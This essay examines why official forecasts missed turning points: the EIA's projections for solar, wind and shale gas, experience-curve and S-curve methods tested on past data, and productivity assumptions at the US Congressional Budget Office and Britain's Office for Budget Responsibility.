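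The yearly figures allow a partial test of these explanations. In the editions of 2009 to 2014, projected solar generation grows until 2016 and then barely rises. In the 2010 edition, it goes from 18.0 billion kilowatt-hours in 2016 to 18.7 billion in 2021. The main federal tax credit for solar was due to shrink after 2016, so the current-law rule can explain the flat stretch. But the rule does not account for the 2010 edition's figure for 2016 being 67 percent too low, because the credit was in force throughout that period, as the EIA had assumed. According to the EIA, poor data on small solar systems before 2014 contributed to this gap. New state policies may have contributed too, but much of the gap probably came from costs falling faster than the EIA assumed.

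In March 2016, *Wind and Solar Data Projections from the U.S. Energy Information Administration* responded to complaints that the agency's projections were persistently low and its cost data out of date. The agency also lowered the capital costs it assumed for wind and solar in that year's outlook, and its solar projection for 2021 more than doubled from the previous edition. But Congress had just extended the tax credits, so better cost data alone cannot explain the increase.

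Critics continued to object to the EIA's cost estimates. *Will Faulty Energy Projections Become Reality*, in Green Building Advisor, said the agency's renewable costs for 2022 resembled market data from 2015. An opinion article in The Hill complained that a later outlook priced new solar farms at nearly double what a government laboratory had reported for the previous year. These are advocates' arguments, but they have some support, since the 2017 edition's solar projection was 38 percent too low after only four years. However, the 2016 edition overestimated wind generation in 2021 by 14 percent, and the 2020 edition overestimated solar by 11 percent.

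### The shale gas break

In 2005 the United States imported about a sixth of its natural gas. The agency's outlook that year projected that net imports would more than double by 2021, to 8.1 trillion cubic feet, or over a quarter of consumption. Instead, the country became a net exporter in 2017. The outlook projected 2021 consumption to within 1 percent but underestimated US production, which reached 34.1 trillion cubic feet rather than the projected 21.8 trillion.

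The extra gas came mostly from shale, a dense rock that producers learned to exploit by drilling long horizontal wells and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. The EIA dates the unprecedented productivity gains to around 2008. In some years, production exceeded even the agency's High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumed larger resources and faster technical progress than the central projection.

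The EIA adjusted its natural gas projections gradually. It projected net imports in 2021 of 3.3 trillion cubic feet in its 2008 edition, 1.6 trillion in 2011 and almost zero in 2012. The 2013 edition was the first to project net exports by 2021, at about a ninth of the eventual amount. The projections lagged for years even though gas had many established companies behind it and its growth didn't depend on tax credits for solar or wind.

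This record weakens the charge that the EIA was biased toward fossil fuels. For 2006 to 2021, its projections of coal-fired generation missed by an average of 513 billion kilowatt-hours, compared with 281 billion for gas, 74 billion for wind and 38 billion for solar. About 98 percent of the coal projections were too high, and 92 percent of the gas projections were too low. (One sentence in the 2022 review gives the wrong direction for the gas error, but the tables are clear.) The 2010 edition underestimated gas-fired generation in 2021 by two and a half times as much as it underestimated wind and solar combined. The EIA overestimated coal, the established fuel, and underestimated its three growing rivals. Solar has the largest percentage errors of the three partly because it started from almost nothing.

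But the gas error makes the EIA's treatment of renewables look worse in one respect, because expensive gas helps wind and solar compete. In its 2026 outlook, the EIA projects more than five times as much new wind capacity if gas is scarce as if it is plentiful. The 2006 to 2010 editions projected a 2019 gas price for power plants that was roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times the actual price, after inflation. That should have raised their wind and solar projections, yet these were still far too low. The errors in renewable costs and policies must therefore have been larger than the shortfall in those projections alone would indicate.

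Gas price projections also erred in both directions. The 1996 to 2000 editions projected a 2005 price that was 58 to 66 percent too low. Cheap gas in the 1990s and expensive gas in the 2000s each influenced projections for years when prices turned out very different.

### Electric cars, batteries and changes of method

The EIA's 2022 review covers 27 main measures, but its tables include no scores for grid batteries or electric cars. Both are central to the current outlook, and the projection for cars depends heavily on one set of rules. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued tailpipe standards that tighten for model years 2027 to 2032. The EIA projects that with those standards, the electric share of US car sales will reach about 53 percent by 2032 and then level off. Without them, it projects a slow rise to about 20 percent by 2050. Both projections account for the early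 end of federal tax credits for electric cars.

The projection levels off after 2032, much as the solar projections did after 2016, because growth stops when the policy stops getting stronger. That part of the projection could prove too low if electric cars keep getting cheaper. It would be too high if the standards were repealed, because the Counterfactual Baseline reflects only the rules in force in December 2025. In the EIA's alternative case, sales in the 2030s would then be less than half the Baseline level. The current-law rule had the opposite effect on solar projections, which were too low because Congress kept renewing a subsidy.

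An error in projected sales takes a long time to show up in the number of electric cars on the road, because new vehicles stay in use for 18 to 28 years. If a car lasts 18 years and the fleet stays the same size, overestimating the electric share of one year's sales by 30 percentage points raises the projected electric share of the fleet by less than 2 points. A projection of the fleet can therefore look accurate long after the sales projection has failed. In the projections for 2050, electric cars make up 40 to 46 percent of the US fleet with the EPA standards and about 18 percent without them. Without the standards, the country also uses 3 million more barrels of liquid fuel a day that year, and utilities sell 9 percent less electricity.

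Battery costs matter most where regulation is weakest. Without the standards, the EIA expects sales of electric and other zero-emission trucks to start rising only in the 2040s, when batteries become cheap enough for some lighter models. A faster fall in battery prices would bring that date forward. The projection for grid batteries also depends on the one for solar, because storage in the model grows largely in step with solar capacity. If the EIA underestimates solar again, it will probably underestimate grid batteries too.

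The EIA now assumes faster learning than it once did. In *The National Energy Modeling System* (2003), it assumed that the cost of a revolutionary technology would fall by 10 percent with each of the first three doublings and 5 percent with each of the next five. The 2026 rates for such technologies, including offshore wind, are 20 and 10 percent. After six doublings, the cost would be 62 percent of the original under the old rates and 37 percent under the new ones.

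The agency skipped its 2024 outlook to rework NEMS. Critics had complained for years that its projections for wind and solar were too low, but the 2025 edition drew the opposite criticism. The Institute for Energy Research, a think tank critical of renewable subsidies, objected that Biden-era policies drove the new electricity projections. A current-law baseline had to include those subsidies, but Congress changed them later in 2025. The assumption that current law would continue made earlier editions too low for wind and solar, and it may make this one too high.

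The EIA's reviews used to cover only its central projection, but the data it released in 2026 include most of the alternative cases, so outsiders can test whether the ranges were wide enough. The current range for technology costs looks narrow compared with how far solar costs have fallen. In the EIA's most optimistic case for zero-carbon power, costs in 2050 are only 40 percent below those in the Baseline.

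## Cost and growth curves as an alternative, and where they fail

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that a forecast published in 2010 used a simple experience curve to predict solar costs in 2020, and was far more accurate than any projection of the time from the IEA or the large climate-policy models. Simple curves have done much worse at forecasting how much solar power the world would install, which was a harder problem.

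### How an experience curve works

The rule that the EIA's model uses to lower costs as the world builds more is an experience curve. It is also known as Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who proposed it for aircraft in 1936. Measured from a chosen starting point, it is:

c = c₀ (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here c₀ and x₀ are the unit cost and cumulative production at the start, c and x are their later values, and the learning rate is again 1 − 2^(−b). A rate of 20 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Koomey puts the historical rate for solar panels at 20 to 25 percent.

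Suppose 100 units of a technology already exist, companies install 40 more in the first year, and the learning rate is 20 percent. The fall in cost then depends on how many units companies install in each later year.

| | Flat additions | Additions growing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total installed after ten years | 500 | about 2,890 |
| Cost after ten years, relative to the start | about 60% | about 34% |
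| Fall in cost during the tenth year | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Time until the cost halves | about 19 years | about 6½ years |

A forecaster who assumes flat additions will therefore project a cost about three-quarters higher than on the growth path, and can then cite that cost as the reason few people will buy, which supports the original assumption. The IEA's forecasts of flat solar additions could have been reinforced in this way, although cost assumptions explain only part of their error.

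The argument assumes that producing more makes a technology cheaper, though Way and colleagues say that experience goes along with things that lower costs, such as research spending, rather than lowering them directly. The main rival is a generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of how much companies produce. The two laws give the same path while cumulative production grows at a steady rate, as in the right-hand column of the table, where the cost falls by 10.3 percent every year. They diverge only when growth speeds up or slows down. If Moore's law is correct, a flat forecast no longer raises its own projected cost. But it is then even harder to defend, because it implies that people won't buy more of the technology even as it keeps getting cheaper at the old pace.

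### Tests on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules with hindcasts. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year, they fitted each rule to the data up to that point and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule combining both laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so the choice of rule mattered relatively little.

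Wright's law had an advantage that a real forecaster would not have, because the researchers gave it the actual later production figures, whereas Moore's law needs only the date. Their data also contained too few technologies whose production had stopped growing exponentially, so the test can't show which law forecasts better when production growth slows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) makes the same comparison and again finds Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's nearly always was too, by a similar amount.

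A planner also needs to know how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average trend plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of the squared yearly shock, is

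(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from accumulated shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. For a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the two terms are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from having too short a history. With 33 yearly changes, τ²/m drops to about 12.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. After they added a term for this clustering, tuned to the same data, the predicted range of errors matched the actual range well. At horizons beyond 11 years, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast. Few of the data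 series are that long, so the evidence is thinner, but it suggests that extending trends makes long-range forecasts a little too optimistic.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and extending their price trend implies a price of about $0.15 in 2030, excluding inflation. The same forecast gives about a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013. An official projection with only one cost path could not show that a fall was likely but not certain.

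### Experts and energy models

Agencies that do not extrapolate usually rely on expert judgment. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked forecasts from various earlier years against 2019 costs for six energy technologies. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research center CMCC, the study compared structured expert surveys with four statistical methods based on either time or installed capacity. The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, adds that the central statistical forecasts were closer to actual costs than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, over horizons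 of ten years at most.

But both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. If so, past data on each technology could not have revealed it, and spreading a forecast over several energy technologies would not have helped much, because the errors were in the same direction.

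Experts clearly failed to forecast the cost of wind power. Specialists surveyed in 2020 for *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* expected costs in 2050 to be half what specialists had predicted five years earlier.

The gap was wider still for integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the United Nations climate panel. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections from nine modeling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. At that rate, it falls by 80 percent over a decade, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

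Many of these models already include Wright's law, but they also limit how fast a technology can spread and set "floor costs" below which its price can never fall. Without such limits, a model that accounts for future savings from learning may project solar plants being built faster than anyone could build them in practice. But actual solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and such limits always push projections toward higher costs and less deployment. The EIA's shrinking learning rates have a similar but weaker effect.

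Way and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds a range of error to Wright's law, on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers (machines that split water to make hydrogen). Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95 percent ranges. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate because the cost record was short and erratic. As in the earlier hindcasts, the researchers used actual deployment figures. They say they forecast costs for a given level of deployment, not deployment itself. Their best-known conclusion, that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars, therefore depends on a deployment path they chose.

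The learning rate can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* fits an experience curve to the cost of launching payloads into space and finds signs that the curve became steeper after 2010. If it did, the rule that forecasters rely on during regime changes also changed, and a curve fitted to earlier launches would have overestimated later costs.

Forecasters must also decide which production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* shows that electrolyzer projections can differ materially even with the same learning rate, depending on whether forecasters pool experience across designs, regions and parts of a project or count it separately. Suppose 10 units of a new design are in use, within a wider family of 100, and companies build another 100 units of the new design. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the design's cost falls by 54 percent if only its own production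 counts, but by 20 percent if the whole family's does, and either assumption can be reasonable.

### Is solar just a winner chosen afterwards?

Solar power is the standard example of a successful experience curve, but a skeptic may object that people cite it because it succeeded. Among dozens of technologies, a few will fall steadily in cost for decades partly by luck, and any method that extends the trend will appear accurate for those few.

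Solar's rate of cost decline was not exceptional. In Farmer and Lafond's data, solar module prices fell by about 10 percent a year, and about a dozen of the other 52 technologies improved at least as fast, including transistors, polyester fiber and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond measured hindcast errors across all 53 technologies, most of which do not feature in debates about energy policy.

The skeptic has a stronger case against how those 53 technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and Brazilian ethanol. They judged this from each technology's full record, which a forecaster working partway through that period would not have had. They later checked their results by removing half of the remaining technologies at random, but that check cannot show the effect of leaving out the original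 13. Nagy and colleagues did not require costs to have fallen, but they needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which a product that fails early is unlikely to have.

These studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Farmer co-wrote the 2013, 2015 and 2022 papers, and most of the data in the 2015 paper come from the database that Nagy and collaborators built.

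Most technologies do not get cheaper at all. Way and colleagues point out that inflation-adjusted fossil fuel prices are close to what they were 140 years ago, and that carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Anyone who expects each new energy technology to repeat solar's success will therefore usually be wrong. Extending each technology's own cost record avoids this mistake, because it projects a flat cost for carbon capture and a falling one for solar. By 2010, solar modules had been getting cheaper for three decades, so forecasters could identify them as an improving technology without hindsight. The fact that most technologies don't get cheaper does not excuse the official solar cost projections.

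A technology too new to have a record is much harder to judge. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes an approach in which experts rate a design's complexity and how much each project needs customizing, and researchers then take a learning rate from older technologies with similar ratings. Applied to solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the approach gave cost ranges that overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. That is encouraging, but the test covered only three technologies, whose outcomes were already known. Way and colleagues note that modularity, a related characteristic, explains only a small part of why some technologies improve faster than others.

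### Nuclear power

In the 1970s, nuclear output grew about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have grown in recent decades. Forecasters at the time expected much of that growth to continue, but output leveled off, and their projections of nuclear capacity proved far too high. Compound growth makes this mistake easy. Wind power has grown by 23 percent a year for 30 years, according to Way and colleagues. At that rate, output rises about eightfold in ten years and more than sixtyfold in twenty.

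Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of electricity from new American reactors also rose, generally two- to threefold, and that expert forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Part of the increase paid for safer plants, so later nuclear power was not quite the same product. Still, expert judgment does not always favor established technologies, since experts were far too optimistic about nuclear power and, in 2015, far too pessimistic about wind.

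A cost curve would probably have been a better guide than either the experts or a growth curve. Once the cost of each new group of reactors began to rise, extending the trend would no longer have predicted cheap nuclear power. A growth curve would not have shown the problem while output was still growing. Way and colleagues stress that solar, wind and batteries, unlike nuclear power, have combined fast growth with falling costs. Forecasters in the 1970s could have checked whether nuclear costs were falling, at least once they had several years of construction costs, but one failure is not enough to show how reliable this check is.

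### Growth curves and their ceilings

Farmer and Lafond's paper illustrates the difference between forecasting costs and forecasting quantities. Besides forecasting solar costs, they extended the past growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. That will be far too high, since solar panels supplied a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and electricity is only part of energy consumption. They gave no error estimates for this extrapolation and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. For contrast, they cited an IEA scenario with high renewable use in which solar did not reach 16 percent of electricity until 2050, which now looks too low.

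Growth eventually slows as a market fills up, so forecasters often fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the date at which the technology reaches half its ceiling. Early data barely constrain L. With k at 0.3, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint 2.3 years later barely changes the early part of the curve. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 might stand at 20 today, while the curve with a ceiling of 2,000 would stand at 20.2, a difference that ordinary errors in the data would hide. Twenty years later, the two would stand at about 890 and 1,610.

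*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, finds that logistic curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate a technology's ceiling. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 technologies with a known ceiling and fitted curves to their early growth. When the technologies had reached 5 percent of their ceiling, the median estimate was only about 40 percent of the true value, even though the fitted model had the right form. The bias lasted until 30 to 40 percent of the curve was visible. A more common fitting method had a smaller median bias, but its estimates were widely scattered, with the middle half ranging from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. An agency that replaced its flat projections with standard S-curves could therefore continue to underestimate young technologies, and Wagenvoort notes that the same problem affects fits to early AI adoption.

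The thesis also offers a remedy, which is to use the shapes of past S-curves to narrow the forecast for the next one. Wagenvoort tested it on 120 mature technologies, ranging from canals to mobile phones. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its eventual ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, sometimes many decades ahead. But the sample includes only technologies that reached at least 80 percent of their estimated ceiling, and data cleaning removed any later decline. The test therefore shows how well the method forecasts a technology that completes its S-curve, but provides much less evidence about the chance that a promising one will stall.

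The method does not give high forecasts for every renewable technology. Its median forecast for wind in 2050 is about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, below many of the scenarios that the United Nations climate panel collected. For solar, the median is about 80,000 terawatt-hours, roughly ten times the typical scenario and comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90 percent range for solar runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours. The upper end is nearly six times today's total useful energy, and the method does not directly model limits from electricity grids or supply chains. The range is wide because early growth reveals little about later growth, so it is of little use to a grid planner.

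Wagenvoort's correction for the low bias in standard S-curves can be checked sooner, because it puts world solar capacity at about 9,000 GW in 2030, up from 1,852 GW in 2024. Wagenvoort offers the figure to illustrate the method and warns that the solar data are too noisy for the correction to handle well. Given SolarPower Europe's figures for 2025 and 2026, the world would have to install nearly 1,500 GW a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach 9,000 GW, more than twice the current rate.

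## Budget office productivity assumptions in the United States and Britain

A budget office's long-range forecasts depend mainly on how fast it expects output per hour of work to grow. That growth rate has shifted three times in the United States since the early 1970s, and it dropped sharply in Britain around 2008. Official forecasters, like nearly everyone else, took years to accept each change. Their forecasts were too low after the American speedup of the late 1990s and too high after the other three changes.

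### From hours and capital to potential output

CBO starts with potential output, the most that the economy can sustainably produce. It projects potential output with a Solow-type growth model and actual output with a second model (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*).

The growth model has three main inputs. The first is potential labor, the work people would do if the economy were neither overheating nor in a slump. The second is the flow of services from capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The third is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers whatever output growth the other two don't explain. *CBO Forecasts*, a post on the economist J. W. Mason's blog, gives the formula that combines them for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of the country's output:

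Y = A × L^(1−a) × K^a

Y is potential output, A is TFP, L is labor, K is capital services, and a is the weight on capital. CBO works with the version in growth rates:

growth of Y = growth of A + (1 − a) × growth of L + a × growth of K

Suppose a is 0.3, labor grows by 0.5 percent a year, capital by 2 percent and TFP by 1 percent. Potential output then grows by 1 + 0.35 + 0.6 = 1.95 percent a year, and output per hour by 1.45 percent. If TFP growth drops to 0.5 percent, growth in output immediately drops by the same half point. Over time it drops further, because slower growth gives companies less reason to invest. In the standard Solow model, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output. Replacing the growth of K with the growth of Y and rearranging gives:

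growth of Y = growth of L + (growth of A) / (1 − a)

In the long run, the half-point fall in TFP growth therefore lowers output growth by 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.7 points.

For the rest of the economy, CBO mostly extends the past trend in labor productivity. *CBO Forecasts* points out that almost every input except the labor force is an extended trend. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the most awkward of these inputs because nobody observes it directly. Statisticians calculate it by subtracting the contributions of labor and capital from output growth, so forecasters have to extend the trend without knowing what caused it.

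CBO's long-run figure for TFP growth is a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years. The long window keeps a few good or bad years from looking like a new trend, but it also makes the figure slow to reflect a real change. Suppose TFP growth drops by 1 percentage point and stays there. An equally weighted 25-year average would fall by only 0.2 points in the first five years and would take more than 12 years to fall by 0.5 points. Giving recent years more weight would shorten the delay.

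CBO then adds the effects of policies and economic changes that differ markedly from those of the past 25 years. For example, the recent surge in immigration lowers average TFP over the next five years because the new workers are younger and less educated than the existing workforce. The scientists and engineers among them slowly raise it over ten years. CBO's latest outlook also includes a boost from the spread of generative AI. CBO can add only the effects of changes it has already identified, and many of these effects are small. Betz gives CBO's estimate that $500 billion of extra federal infrastructure spending would raise GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if paid for by cutting other spending, or by 0.05 percent if paid for by borrowing.

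### What a tenth of a point costs

CBO (2024) calculated that if productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points a year less than it had forecast, starting in January 2024, GDP in 2034 would be 1.4 percent lower than in the forecast. That difference is more than ten times the effect of the infrastructure program.

Losing 0.1 percentage points a year for eleven years adds up to only about 1.1 percent. The labor force, which is 0.2 percent smaller in this scenario, accounts for part of the remainder, and lower investment presumably accounts for most of the rest.

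A smaller economy brings in less tax. The annual deficit would be $71 billion larger in 2034, and the total for 2025 to 2034 would be $304 billion larger. Nearly a quarter of the ten-year cost falls in the final year, because the gap in output widens every year and the government pays interest on what it has already borrowed. Slower growth also brings some savings, since it slightly reduces federal spending and lowers the interest rate on ten-year Treasury notes by about 0.1 percentage points.

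An equal error in labor force growth would cost less than half as much, $142 billion. It would leave the labor force 1.0 percent smaller and GDP 0.7 percent lower in 2034, about what the growth formula implies with a labor weight of 0.7. In the 2026 update of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, the ten-year cost of a 0.1-point error ranges from $166 billion to $379 billion across four scenarios. The range two years earlier was $142 billion to $324 billion.

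These rules of thumb work in both directions, so productivity growth 0.1 points faster than forecast would reduce deficits by about as much. CBO found that users can scale the productivity rule up to a difference of about half a point a year. A shortfall of that size would add roughly $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade. The estimates become unreliable for larger differences, and all three breaks in American productivity growth since the 1970s were at least twice the half-point limit.

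### The three American breaks

In a review of its forecasting record, CBO identifies three shifts in the growth of output per hour at nonfarm businesses. The table shows the error a forecaster would have made by extending the old growth rate past each shift. The last column is a judgment based mainly on CBO's account of the causes.

| Break | Growth before | Growth after | Error per year, in points | Error in output per hour after five years | Cause |
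|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 2.8% | about 1.5% | about +1.3 | about +7% | Largely unexplained |
| 1997 | about 1.5% | over 3% | −1.5 or worse | about −7% or worse | Technological |
| 2006 | over 3% | 1.4% | +1.6 or worse | about +8% or worse | Partly financial, otherwise unexplained |

Actual forecast errors differed from these naive errors because output also depends on hours worked and recessions, and forecasters made partial adjustments. But the naive errors are large compared with those of CBO, whose five-year forecasts of output growth since 1979 have missed by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year.

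CBO's forecasting record starts in 1976, too late to test whether it could have predicted the 1974 break in productivity growth. By 1976 productivity had been growing slowly for two years, after a quarter-century of rapid growth. Most forecasters still expected the old trend to prevail, which is partly why their forecasts of output growth for the late 1970s were too high. In the 1980s CBO's forecasts were too low, which suggests the adjustment took about six years, though two recessions early in the decade make it hard to date. CBO attributes the break partly to the 1973 recession, but a recession alone cannot explain more than twenty years of slow growth, so most of the break remains unexplained.

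Forecasters had seen productivity grow by about 1.5 percent a year for more than two decades, and after 1997 they underestimated the new, faster trend for several years. As a result, their projections of output growth were too low and their projections of inflation were too high. CBO attributes the speedup to faster technological progress, especially in information technology, and to heavy investment in the new equipment, which gave each worker more capital. This is the only one of the three breaks with a clear technological cause.

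Some of that underestimate comes from a later change in the statistics. In 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, began to count spending on software as investment and changed how it measured some consumer prices. Largely because of these changes, it raised its estimate of average annual GDP growth from 1992 to 1998 by 0.4 percentage points. Forecasters in 1996 were therefore extrapolating from official data that understated growth. CBO compares its old forecasts with the newest data, so its measured errors for the 1990s partly reflect redefinitions that it could not have predicted.

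In an opinion article, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes CBO for consistently underestimating growth from 1996 to 2000, when the economy grew by 4.4 percent a year, and similar growth from 1983 to 1989. It calls extending historical trends "just lazy". But growth slowed after 2000, and a forecaster who had expected 4.4 percent growth to continue would have made much larger errors than CBO did.

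### The surplus projection of January 2001

The best-known American budget forecast from this period came in January 2001, near the end of the productivity boom, when CBO projected federal surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits totaling about $6.1 trillion. The projection can easily look like the result of assuming the boom would continue.

A productivity slowdown does not explain the return to deficit in 2002, because output per hour kept growing by more than 3 percent a year until 2005. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and funded two wars and a new prescription drug benefit for older people. CBO had to assume current law, so its projection could not have included any of this. In 2012, the agency attributed more than two-thirds of the swing from surplus to deficit to legislation. Tax cuts alone accounted for about a quarter of the swing.

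The rest came from changes in the economy and from errors in estimating how much tax a given economy would yield. A recession began in March 2001, and falling share prices reduced taxes on capital gains. Forecasters also expected wages to keep growing at their historical average. Instead, labor's share of national income fell in the early 2000s, for reasons economists still only partly understand. Wages, which the government taxes heavily, can therefore fall short of forecasts even when productivity does not.

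Slower productivity growth contributed to the error in the surplus projection only in the second half of the decade, when it overlapped with the financial crisis. The error is therefore weak evidence that CBO misjudged productivity.

### The slowdown after 2006

CBO misjudged the next break much more clearly. *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, compares two of the agency's estimates of potential growth at nonfarm businesses between 2000 and 2015. Its 2005 estimate was 3.43 percent a year, and its 2015 estimate was 2.45 percent. The lower rate put potential output in 2015 about 13.3 percent below the earlier estimate.

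Almost half of that revision came from slower growth in hours, as fewer people took part in the labor force and workweeks became shorter. Under CBO's growth formula, the rest, roughly 7 percent of potential output, must come from TFP and capital. This is still a very large error, but attributing the whole 13.3 percent to a misjudged productivity trend makes it look almost twice as large as it was.

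CBO revised its forecasts gradually. It had expected productivity growth to recover once the economy did, as it had after earlier recessions, according to Brookings' *The bad news in the CBO report*. When productivity growth did not recover, CBO cut its forecast of economic growth for 2014 to 2018 from 2.7 to 2.5 percent a year, eight years after the break in productivity growth. Its economists thought something more persistent was happening but were not sure what. The CBO analyst Shackleton later reported in *Why Is CBO's Projection of GDP Growth Slower Than Past Rates* that CBO expected output per member of the labor force to grow by less than 1½ percent a year over the next decade. The agency now assumed that part of the recent weakness in total factor productivity would continue.

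CBO says that nobody fully understands the causes of the slowdown. It dates the break to 2006, before the recession of 2007 to 2009 began, so the financial crisis is unlikely to have started the slowdown. The crisis may have made it worse, because the severe recession and weak recovery reduced investment, which may also have slowed the spread of new technology. Slower labor force growth also reduced investment. There is no obvious technological cause, although some researchers think that structural problems slowed the spread of innovations from one company to another.

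Other forecasters did no better at these turning points. The Federal Reserve also tended to predict too little growth in the 1980s and 1990s and too much after 2000. Its two-year forecasts were about as accurate as CBO's, even though it allows for expected changes in taxes and spending, while CBO has to assume that current law will stay in place. That rule was therefore probably not the main reason CBO missed the turning points.

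Private forecasters did about as well as CBO over five years. The Blue Chip consensus overestimated output growth by an average of 0.1 points a year, and CBO overestimated it by 0.2 points. Presidential administrations were less cautious and less accurate than CBO, with forecasts that were 0.5 points too high on average.

### Britain's expected recovery

Productivity growth slowed across the rich world, and Britain's fell the most among the G7 countries. British output per hour grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year from 1998 to 2007, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). It then grew by 0.6 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4 percent from 2020 to 2024.

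When the government set up the OBR in 2010, the agency had good reason to expect productivity to rebound. For half a century, British productivity had returned to a trend of about 2.25 percent a year within a few years of every recession. Each year without a rebound weakened the argument, but the OBR changed its forecasts slowly. In March 2016 it projected that productivity growth would rise from 1.4 percent that year to 2 percent in 2019 and 2020, according to City AM's *Productivity growth*. Over five years, that path would have raised output per hour by about 9 percent, compared with 3 percent at the average growth rate of the 2010s.

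Plotted together, the OBR's successive forecasts look like the reverse of the IEA's solar chart, because they climbed while actual productivity stayed nearly flat.

| | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| OBR assumption for the final forecast year, March 2016 | 2.0% |
| The same, November 2017 | 1.2% |
| The same, March 2025 | about 1.25% |
| The same, November 2025 | 1.0% |
| Actual average, 2010–2019 | 0.6% |
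| Actual average, 2020–2024 | 0.4% |

The largest cut came in November 2017. *Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025), a paper for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, found that the OBR lowered its forecast for the final year by 0.6 percentage points. The OBR describes the cut to its medium-term assumption as 0.5 points. The agency did not give the post-crisis period substantially more weight until seven years after its founding and nine years after the crisis.

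The OBR's 2018 long-term projections still assumed that productivity growth would rise after the five-year forecast, reaching 2 percent a year from 2030–31. After forty years, output per hour is 37 percent higher with growth of 2 percent a year than with growth of 1.2 percent. A government could therefore read a pessimistic five-year forecast alongside fifty-year debt projections that assumed productivity growth would return most of the way to its old trend.

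By March 2025 the OBR's assumption for productivity growth was roughly halfway between the averages of the decades before and after the crisis. The agency acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. A halfway assumption hedges between the view that the slowdown is temporary and the view that it is permanent, so if either is correct, the forecast will be wrong in the same direction every year. Actual growth stayed near or below the post-crisis average, so the OBR kept overestimating it, though by less than before.

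### The 2025 downgrade

In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) lowered its medium-term assumption for productivity growth from 1.3 percent a year (1.25 before rounding) to 1.0 percent. The whole change came from total factor productivity, whose expected growth fell from 1.1 to 0.8 percent a year. The OBR left the contribution of capital at 0.2 points and growth in labor supply at 0.5 percent, so its forecast for potential output growth fell from 1.8 to 1.5 percent a year.

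The OBR's briefing paper *Forecasting productivity* (2025) sets out its reasoning. The economy had failed to rebound from the pandemic and the energy crisis, so the OBR thought it less likely that a delayed recovery was still coming. It also expects several long-running trends to hold productivity back. Trade has stopped growing as a share of the economy, and the OBR expects that share to shrink. Finance, manufacturing and information technology contribute less to productivity growth than they did before the crisis. More people work in health and social care, where productivity is lower. But the OBR also expects the effects of past shocks to fade and AI to add a little to growth by 2030.

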